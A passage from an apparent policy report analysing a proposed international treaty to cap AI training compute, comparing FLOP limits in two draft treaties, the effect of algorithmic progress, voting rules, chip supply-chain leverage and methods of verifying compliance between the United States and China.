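| Can customs officers stop them? | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| What can replace them? | Other chemicals | Newer chips, or better algorithms on fewer chips | A smaller, more efficient run | Another model of similar ability |
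| Can others copy them? | Only by building a factory | Only with a very advanced factory | Yes, with enough chips, data and skill | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can the owner destroy them and prove it? | Yes | Yes, in front of inspectors | The owner can stop a run but not undo it | The owner can delete a model but not prove that no copy remains |
| Who makes them? | Chemical companies in many countries | A handful of companies | A few companies at the frontier, many below it | The same companies, but anyone can hold a copy |

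Barnett argues that an agreement has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run it. Members could watch the large data centres much more easily than every small one that might hold a copy.

Joining late achieves less under a limit on compute or training runs than it did under the ozone treaty. When China joined that treaty in 1991, it agreed to phase out chemicals it would otherwise have kept making. A state that trained a dangerous model and then joined the Compute Agreement would still have the model, and its membership would prevent only later ones. A hold-out might even see an advantage in waiting to join until it had trained the models it wanted.

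### Measuring a training run

Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total for a run is:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

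Suppose the Compute Agreement sets its limit at 10^24 operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach the limit. A company with 10,000 chips would reach it in about three days, and one with 100,000 in about seven hours.

The answer also depends on numerical precision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in only two years. They assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers in the example but let the chip work about twice as fast. The team, which includes Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments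 to halt the development of superintelligence.

An agreement therefore has to define which operations count. The MIRI draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting operations on shorter numbers. Companies do most of their training with shorter numbers, so under that text a company could argue that most of its operations did not count.

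### The limits in two drafts

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but they differ on almost everything else.

| Provision | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of older models prohibited above | No separate limit | 10^23 FLOP |
| Supervision begins at | 10^21 FLOP, under each state's own rules | 10^22 FLOP, with approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
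| Largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites | No number | 16 H100s or the equivalent |
| Existing models above the limit | States must prohibit their possession and use | Members may go on using them |

How a treaty treats existing models greatly affects how much a state gives up by joining. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Under Miotti's text, a state that joined would have to withdraw all of its models above that level from use, probably including the products that earn its AI companies most of their money. The MIRI draft would let those companies keep selling their existing models, so the United States would give up much less by joining.

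The MIRI draft would require closer supervision. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company would have to report its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse. A set of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 FLOP in one to three weeks, depending on the assumptions. An American university laboratory could therefore need a Chinese official's permission for a fairly modest experiment.

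Both drafts would also limit training runs to well below the size that the leading companies already use. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They describe their figures as best guesses.

The Compute Agreement could start with a higher limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest run today took 10^26 FLOP and that trend continued, a limit of 10^27 would begin to restrict companies after about 17 months. Governments would find this limit easier to agree to, but companies could train models with ten times the compute of today's largest run before it had any effect.

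### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI paper, uses an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. If an agreement limited training runs to 10^24 FLOP, a run at the limit two years later could produce a model that would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. To keep the permitted models from becoming more capable, the members would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by then.

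MIRI's papers take the threefold figure from a single 2024 study of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95 percent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. A separate estimate, based on the falling price of running openly released models, is 3.2-fold a year, close to the middle of that range.

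Other estimates are higher and less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and compared their scores with the compute used to train them. Its central estimate is that better algorithms bring a sixfold gain each year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, the paper had to estimate how much compute helps by itself, and it had enough data to do this for only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

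The table applies several of these rates to a limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last column gives the time until the limit would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the size at which supervision begins in the MIRI draft.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run at the old limit can do after two years | Limit needed after two years | Time until the limit has to reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 times as much | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
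| 3-fold | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times as much | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same pace. With threefold gains each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

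The gains may be slower for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade for runs of around 10^22 FLOP, or a little more than twofold a year. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same decade could be only twentyfold. Most of the improvement in larger runs came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This is mildly encouraging for a limit that has to be lowered over time, although the tiny runs are a million times smaller than even the 10^22 FLOP runs.

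There is also evidence that a cap on compute would hold back the most capable models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger runs. Frontier compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 in the period studied, while algorithmic improvements that developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But a developer under a tight cap would be working below the frontier, and the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

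The same paper finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability can differ by a factor of up to 61 between developers. The same FLOP limit may therefore affect developers quite unequally. If American companies had better methods, they could build stronger models than Chinese companies under the same cap, and Beijing would have a reason to ask for a higher cap.

Members could try to slow the progress that loosens the limit by restricting research. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as research on distributed training methods and better AI chips. If the restrictions worked, the limit would hardly need to change. But members would have to accept controls on what their scientists study and publish, which no treaty on CFCs required. In the United States, these controls might conflict with the constitutional right to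 free speech. A 1979 case about a magazine's plan to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works could have settled a similar question, but the government dropped it.

### Training that the main limit can miss

Companies usually keep training a model after its main run, for example to improve its reasoning or programming. This is called post-training, and the MIRI draft extends the term to any training of a model that existed before the agreement. The draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant for those older models. Without it, a company could keep improving a model it had trained with 10^26 FLOP by using runs just under 10^24 FLOP.

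The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a company could propose ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, although inspectors would have to approve each one. A limit on training also does not stop a company from getting better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it replies.

A developer might instead divide a large run among many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If the connections between sites caused no delay, the clusters could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days. Real connections would slow the run, but researchers are working on training methods that need less communication. The MIRI draft counts chips that work on the same task over a network as one cluster, so such a run would be illegal, but it would still have to be detected.

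The ozone treaty mainly restricted new supplies of CFCs, and the CFC in an old refrigerator could leak only once. An AI chip that is already installed can do repeated forbidden runs for years. The MIRI draft therefore gives members 120 days to find and register every cluster of more than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Monitoring only new chips would not be enough, because a state with 10,000 hidden chips could reach the limit in three days, however many monitored chips there were elsewhere.

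Barnett adds that states may stockpile chips if they expect a limit, so long negotiations could make the problem worse. For now, though, most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Chips are also typically useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value unless its owner could replace the chips.

### Agreeing to limits that nobody can foresee

If training efficiency tripled every year, a state that joined the Compute Agreement at a limit of 10^24 FLOP might have to accept about 10^23 within two years and 10^22 in a little over four. It could not know the actual schedule when it joined, because that would depend on future discoveries. American senators would therefore be consenting to a limit that they knew would change.

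A state that dislikes its later obligations can normally leave a treaty. But under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them. It would lose its AI industry by leaving, so it would have to be very confident about the future limits before it joined.

In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that decisions by the ozone treaty's members about exemptions were not law that American judges could enforce. If the Compute Agreement's members lowered the limit, the United States might therefore be obliged to comply while its companies remained legally free to ignore the new limit. Congress could avoid this by giving a regulator the power to put each change into effect, but it would then be handing over a decision about a very large industry.

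How much a state risks by joining depends largely on who can lower the limit.

| Rule for tightening | Speed | Would a leading power accept it? | Result if the members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Days | Very unlikely | The majority decides |
| Consensus of all members | Months or years | Probably | The old limit stays and loosens |
| Fixed formula | Automatic | Possibly, if it accepts the rate | The limit goes on falling |
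| Council with vetoes for the leading powers | Immediate in an emergency, otherwise as fast as they agree | Most likely | The old limit returns and loosens |

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as the MIRI draft but lets a majority of its council change them. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, none with a veto. If it could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could lower the limit for American and Chinese companies even if both governments objected. The US government has rejected much weaker forms of global governance, and China wants decisions by consensus.

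The ozone treaty originally required adjustments to win a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of all members' consumption, a rule the London amendment later replaced. A similar rule based on computing power might satisfy the United States, which probably has more than half of the world's total and could block any change by itself. China would have little reason to agree, because it could not block changes alone.

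If changes required consensus, no leading power could be forced to accept a tighter limit, but any member, however small, could block one. In most treaties, a deadlock leaves members' obligations as they were, but during a deadlock over a compute limit, the permitted models would improve every year. States negotiating over autonomous weapons took more than a decade to agree on a mandate to draft an instrument. Over that period, threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would multiply the effective compute allowed under a fixed limit by more than 59,000.

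A formula would remove the need for a vote. The agreement could, for instance, cut the limit by two thirds each year to match threefold annual gains in efficiency. Both leading powers would then know their obligations in advance, which would help considerably when either has to persuade a legislature or its own companies. But the formula could easily be wrong. If the real gain were sixfold, a run at the limit could do four times as much after two years as it did at the start. If research restrictions slowed the gain to 1.5-fold, the same run could do only about a quarter as much, and the limit would be blocking harmless work by companies.

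Gains also arrive unevenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A formula based on the average rate of progress would miss a jump like that when members most needed to respond.

The MIRI draft gives the decision to a council that initially consists only of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. The head of that body can lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft leaves unclear whether one council member could use its veto to cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are up. Other states that joined would be bound by the council's decisions without having a vote, so some might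 refuse to join.

Miotti's draft leaves the matter more open. Its members would review the upper limit at least once a year, and a new international agency would adjust the thresholds. The articles on reviews and on the agency contain no voting rule, and a leading power would probably want one in writing before ratifying.

The United States and China could accept the council with vetoes more easily than the other arrangements, because neither would have to follow an unwelcome change for more than about a month. But this arrangement also makes tightening the limit least certain. A government that wanted a looser limit could get one without arguing for it, by vetoing every reduction and waiting for better algorithms.

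Drafters could reduce this danger by combining the veto with a formula. The limit would decline according to a published schedule unless both leading powers agreed to a different number, and the technical body would keep its thirty-day emergency power. A veto would then preserve the schedule instead of the old limit. This would be harder to win support for in Washington than a simple veto, but easier than a majority vote, because the president could tell the Senate what the limit would be in each future year. A small annual rise in the limit would add to the loosening already happening, though it might otherwise reassure a leader that the restriction was temporary.

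### A narrower supply chain than most chemicals have

Advanced chips are easier to control than chemicals in one major way, because very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Probably only two or three plants use the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

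CFCs had many more makers than AI chips do, and even China and India each had several factories before they were large consumers. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty could build its own CFC factory, but a country outside the chip supply chain could not build its own chip factory soon enough to be useful. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Members of the Compute Agreement could therefore count nearly every new AI chip as it left the factory, and cap total production, as the MIRI draft allows.

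This is a strong argument that an agreement could keep small states from training large models, but it is weaker for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, and China has an emerging industry of its own, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. If the United States stayed out, the other members could try to stop supplies from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but those governments depend on the United States for much of their security and would be reluctant to cut it off.

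Taiwan's position is also awkward because China does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement might cover its chip factories if Beijing did not object.

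Controlling new chips does not affect models that already exist, and it only partly offsets better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a country outside the agreement that could buy no more chips could still, after two years, train a model that would originally have needed nine times as many chips as it has. Barnett considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Members could enforce a limit today mainly by watching a few factories and large data centres. If he is right, they would later have to inspect many small sites as well, and a leading power that delayed joining would face a more intrusive agreement than the one it had turned down.

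## Checking limits on compute well enough for rivals to sign

When David Sacks said in September 2026 that the United States could not verify Chinese promises on AI, he contrasted the problem with nuclear tensions in the Cold War, according to the Associated Press. The contrast has some force, because a data centre doing forbidden work looks much like one doing permitted work. Sacks said that China could exceed a limit without anyone noticing. Trump's remark that a leader doesn't "open it up" points to a second objection, that inspectors with enough access to notice a violation would also learn American companies' secrets. Giving inspectors more access would make violations easier to notice but would also expose more of those secrets.

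Distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes even if the two governments never trusted each other. Washington and Moscow signed their nuclear agreements on much the same basis. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews that history and concludes that, with preparation, checking AI development on thousands of chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would be substantial, because governments would need ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly.

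### How early is early enough?

Inspections can be good enough without catching every violation. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told senators in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By that standard, checks on compliance with the Compute Agreement are adequate if the other members learn of a forbidden training run before it gives the violator a lasting advantage.

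The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, sets numerical targets for detection. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect missing material within a month if it is fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if it is in used reactor fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the agency aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion.

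For a compute limit, the significant quantity would be the number of hidden chips that could finish a forbidden run before anyone noticed. The table shows how long different numbers of Nvidia H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take to reach three possible limits.

| Hidden H100s | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
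| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

If inspectors need a month to notice a hidden site, the significant quantity is about 1,000 chips under a limit of 10^24 FLOP and about 100,000 under a limit of 10^26. A stricter limit is therefore much harder to check. The significant quantity would also shrink each year as training methods improved.

How early members need to detect a violation also depends on how they can respond. Suppose China hid 10,000 H100s and began a 9.5-month run of 10^26 FLOP. If the United States noticed after seven months and had 100,000 H100s in declared data centres, it could finish a run of the same size about a month later, before China did. A state with a lot of spare computing power can therefore tolerate fairly late detection. But responding this way would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, so members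 would presumably first try sanctions or a cut-off of chip supplies, which take longer to work.

### Looking for hidden chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four questions. Does a state have large collections of undeclared chips? Is it using declared chips for undeclared work? Are its descriptions of the declared work true? Does that work follow the rules? Each method of checking works better for some of these questions than for others.

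| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips | Companies keep records; a shared international register is only a proposal |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Location and approximate size | Exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared or altered equipment at known sites | Layout, equipment and number of chips | Exists for nuclear and chemical sites; only proposed for AI treaties |
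| Checks on declared workloads | False accounts of what a company trained | Code, data and models, unless a secure computer does the checking | Prototypes |
| Devices in or beside chips | Undeclared computation | Anything from power use to every operation, depending on the device | Some security features exist; most treaty uses are only proposed |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever people reveal, including unrelated secrets | Exists in other fields |

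Inspectors can use production records to count the chips that leave the factories, then try to find an owner and a location for each large batch. They then visit a random sample of these locations to check that the chips are there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that public and commercial information can already link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

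A million chips is too many to ignore, because together they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. But most of them are probably in scattered small sites or ordinary businesses, and anyone who ran them all in one place would need as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use.

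Satellites can find construction, cooling equipment and heat on that scale without the host's permission. They are much less useful for a site of 10,000 chips, which would draw about 13 megawatts, as many factories do. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, although nobody could rule it out completely. Cooperation from electricity companies would help, but in China they belong to the state under inspection.

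Outside observation might therefore be enough to stop hidden sites from breaking a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it would not be enough for the limit of 10^24 in both published drafts. A state also may not need a hidden site if it can do forbidden work in a known data centre.

### Checking what a known data centre is doing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, cameras, satellite images and environmental samples. Inspectors could use some of these methods at a data centre. They could check the number of chips against the declaration, look for rooms missing from the building plans and leave cameras behind.

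Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace to distinguish it from a permitted one. Inspectors would therefore need records of the computation itself and a way to verify them.

One proposal is to check a company's account of how it trained a model by repeating parts of the training. During training, the company saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, as well as fingerprints of the code and data. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about a file but changes if the file does. Later, the inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random, and the company loads the original files for those stretches onto a computer that both sides trust. The computer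 confirms that the files match the fingerprints and repeats the calculation. If the result is close to the next saved copy, the company's account of that stretch is probably true.

Baker and colleagues note that a company might be able to fake a training record that passes this check, and that researchers have only partial defences against this. The check also covers only the work that the company declares. To find undeclared work, inspectors could measure how much power the chips use, estimate the total computation and subtract everything declared. These estimates would be imprecise. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 5 percent error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days but would need 19 months to reach 10^26.

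Devices built into the chips could be more precise. An AI chip could block unapproved system software and sign a record of every job, which inspectors would compare with the company's declarations. Nvidia and others already sell chips with some of the necessary features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

But a national government is far more capable than the thieves and hackers these features have to stop. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be breakable, and mention a graduate student who defeated an Intel security chip in 2020. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

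Engineers could instead attach separate devices to existing chips to record power use or sample the data passing between them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, think engineers might build and install such devices after only several months of focused work. That seems optimistic. The same report says nobody yet knows how difficult or costly its scheme for recording network traffic would be on a large scale, and Baker and colleagues write that the strongest versions would need redesigned networking equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives lead times of one to five years for similar devices, but adds that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

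Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a cruder fallback, which requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are being used for. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is off, but the rule would be very expensive for a company whose data centres they did not yet know how to check.

### People who might talk

A large training run involves many people, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in technical papers for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Under an agreement, inspectors could interview employees regularly, and members could offer rewards and protection to anyone who reported a violation.

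These programmes could start quickly because they need no new technology. The two main studies disagree about how far to rely on them. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, though they say it is unclear how effective each would be. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable, and too much of a security risk, for an agreement to depend mainly on them. The second view seems safer for an agreement with China, where an employee who reported a secret state project to foreigners could face a very long prison sentence. A violator could also limit a project to a small, loyal team, which would become easier as AI systems took over more of the research.

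Intelligence agencies do not need the host's cooperation, but they too would struggle to detect secret AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests following payments for chip rentals, interviewing researchers and running sting operations against people willing to join a secret project. It also warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only things it needs that take up much physical space.

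### Why five weak methods may not make a strong one

No single method is reliable, so most proposals combine several. Suppose five methods each have a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. Together they have about a 92 percent chance of detecting it, slightly better than the IAEA's target.

The methods are unlikely to be fully independent. All five might depend on the same list of declared sites, for instance, or on chips with the same security flaw. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a violator has found a weakness that defeats every method at once. Even if each method still catches 40 percent of violations on average, the chance that at least one method catches a violation falls to 73 percent. If the chance of a common weakness is 50 percent, the combined detection rate falls to 50 percent,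 only 10 points better than one method alone.

Iraq exploited a weakness in nuclear inspections. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that governments declared. Iraq let them in regularly while it ran a secret weapons programme in undeclared buildings, some of them at the research centre the inspectors were visiting. More frequent visits to the declared buildings would have made little difference. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, though only in states that accept it.

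The five methods may also cover different kinds of cheating. If three look for hidden sites and two watch declared data centres, a violator who uses a declared data centre faces only those two, and the chance of detection falls from 92 percent to 64 percent. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a system is about as good as its defence against the easiest way to cheat, because a sensible violator will choose that way.

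How quickly a violation is found also matters. If each method has a 40 percent chance of finding a violation within a year, with the same chance each month, all five together have only a 19 percent chance of finding it in the first month. That might be acceptable under a high limit, where a hidden run would take most of a year, but not under a low one.

Adding methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the five has a 5 percent chance of wrongly signalling a violation in a given inspection period, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will. Washington and Beijing would soon be accusing each other of violations that had not happened. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from a request for clarification to a closer inspection and then a temporary shutdown of the chips involved. This would avoid some needless crises, but a guilty government could use the time these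 steps take to finish its run.

### Why the leader may fear inspectors more than cheats

China might gain ground on the United States over several months by secretly breaking the limit, but it could catch up in an afternoon if a Chinese inspector copied the best American model. In the entry game, American membership would then improve China's chance of winning if the agreement later collapsed. The state in the lead has more to lose from such a leak, so it might reasonably prefer a risk of undetected cheating to inspections that could give away its advantage.

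*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that arms agreements are scarce because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often makes the other less secure. The United States faced this problem in 1987, during the talks on intermediate-range missiles. It had proposed very intrusive inspections but scaled the proposal back once Moscow seemed ready to accept it, partly because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants.

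The state that is behind can object to inspections too. For most of the Cold War, Moscow treated foreign inspectors as spies, and secrecy hid its weaknesses as well as its strengths. China might similarly prefer not to reveal to the United States exactly how many advanced chips it has. It also has less need to inspect American data centres, since American companies and journalists already publish a great deal about them.

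One way around the problem was to limit only what each side could see from a distance. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with them or deliberately hide what the other side was counting. Satellites could count missile launchers but not the warheads inside each missile, so the interim agreement on offensive arms limited launchers. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. If the Compute Agreement limited only the size of data centres, which satellites can roughly judge, companies would likewise have a strong reason to get more computing out of the permitted chips.

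Later treaties let inspectors in but controlled what they saw, an arrangement negotiators call managed access. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They could X-ray some of the missiles leaving it, but only the section that would distinguish a banned type from a permitted one. Under New START, the host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Hosts normally escorted inspectors throughout their visits.

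The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host take precautions before a challenge inspection, including removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. Logging off the computers in a data centre would defeat the purpose of the inspection, because they are what the inspectors have come to check. The American limits on chemical inspections also show that a legislature may restrict access more than the treaty does.

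For AI, the closest equivalent to the covers on the warheads is a secure computer that examines a company's files and reports only whether they comply. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which the members would build and guard together. An American company would submit its encrypted training records, and China its tests. The computer would confirm that the records matched the fingerprints, run the tests and release a yes or no. Neither government would see the other's material. A yes or no is too short to contain a copy of the model, although China could learn a little from the results of many cleverly chosen tests.

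Nobody has built such a centre, and the two governments would have to agree on whose chips to put in it. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing could not be sure that an American-designed chip had no hidden functions. The members could take apart a random sample of the chips, which would make sabotage riskier but would not rule it out.

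Military data centres would be even harder to check. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from secret military sites so that inspectors can visit the facilities without seeing the sites. They also propose research into inspecting data centres built in shipping containers, which an army could move to an undisclosed location after inspection. Either idea would require the Pentagon and the Chinese military to plan their computing around a treaty that neither has shown any wish to join.

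Counting a company's chips reveals much less of its secret information than checking how it uses them. Baker and colleagues compare chip counts to the locations of nuclear bases, which Washington and Moscow were willing to share. Rival governments could therefore begin by declaring their large data centres and letting escorted inspectors count the chips, before either side had to show anyone its models or code.

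### What governments could check now

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate already assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly, so it is not obviously too optimistic about the technology. But it depends on money and political will, and there has been little sign of either. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100s, for research on one leading family of monitoring devices.

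Sacks was therefore mostly right about a low limit on training runs as things stood in 2026. He was too pessimistic about large undeclared data centres, because intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding them. His remark also gives no reason to think the remaining problems can't be solved.

Some Chinese researchers are already working on those problems with Western colleagues. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper, discusses checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It says the methods vary in maturity and still need research and testing. The two governments could start that testing without a treaty, for example by having engineers from both countries try to defeat the same monitoring device in an empty data centre that holds no secrets.

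## Pressure, payment and the order of joining

Good inspections would make the Compute Agreement safer to join, but a government would still need a reason to join. Other states can try to provide one by penalizing governments that stay out or offering benefits to those that join. They can also choose which states join first. The same methods will not suit both the United States and China, because the two depend on different suppliers.

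### Who can withhold chips from whom

China's main weakness is its shortage of advanced chips. In a post about states that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the MIRI draft, describes who controls each stage of the chip supply. The table builds on that description, adding raw materials and a rough judgement of how much leverage each stage provides over the two leading powers.

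| Stage | Who controls it | Hold over China | Hold over the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly American companies, above all Nvidia | Strong, and already in use | None |
| Manufacture | TSMC in Taiwan, with only a couple of plants for most AI chips | Strong | Strong in theory, but Taiwan relies on American protection |
| Lithography | ASML in the Netherlands, for the most advanced machines | Strong | Slow, because machines already delivered keep working |
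| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | Strong | Partial, because Micron is American |
| Raw materials | China, for gallium, graphite and some others | None | Strong, but not specific to AI |

Washington can therefore use almost the whole supply chain against Beijing, as long as its allies help. It also has ways to make them help, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the United States claims legal control over many foreign goods made with American technology.

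Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea depend on American protection, so they would have to be very frightened of American AI to use the same chip supply chain against the United States. If they did, American companies would run short of new chips, but the millions already installed would keep working for years.

Withholding chips does not automatically give even China a reason to join a treaty. A threat gives a state a reason to join only if joining would end the threat, and Washington has not publicly offered to lift its chip controls in exchange for a Chinese promise to limit training runs. At present the controls mostly give China a reason to build its own chip industry. The MIRI team thinks China's progress on this is slow, so the United States still has something to trade, though it will be worth less each year.

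### The chip rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country's data centre. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments.

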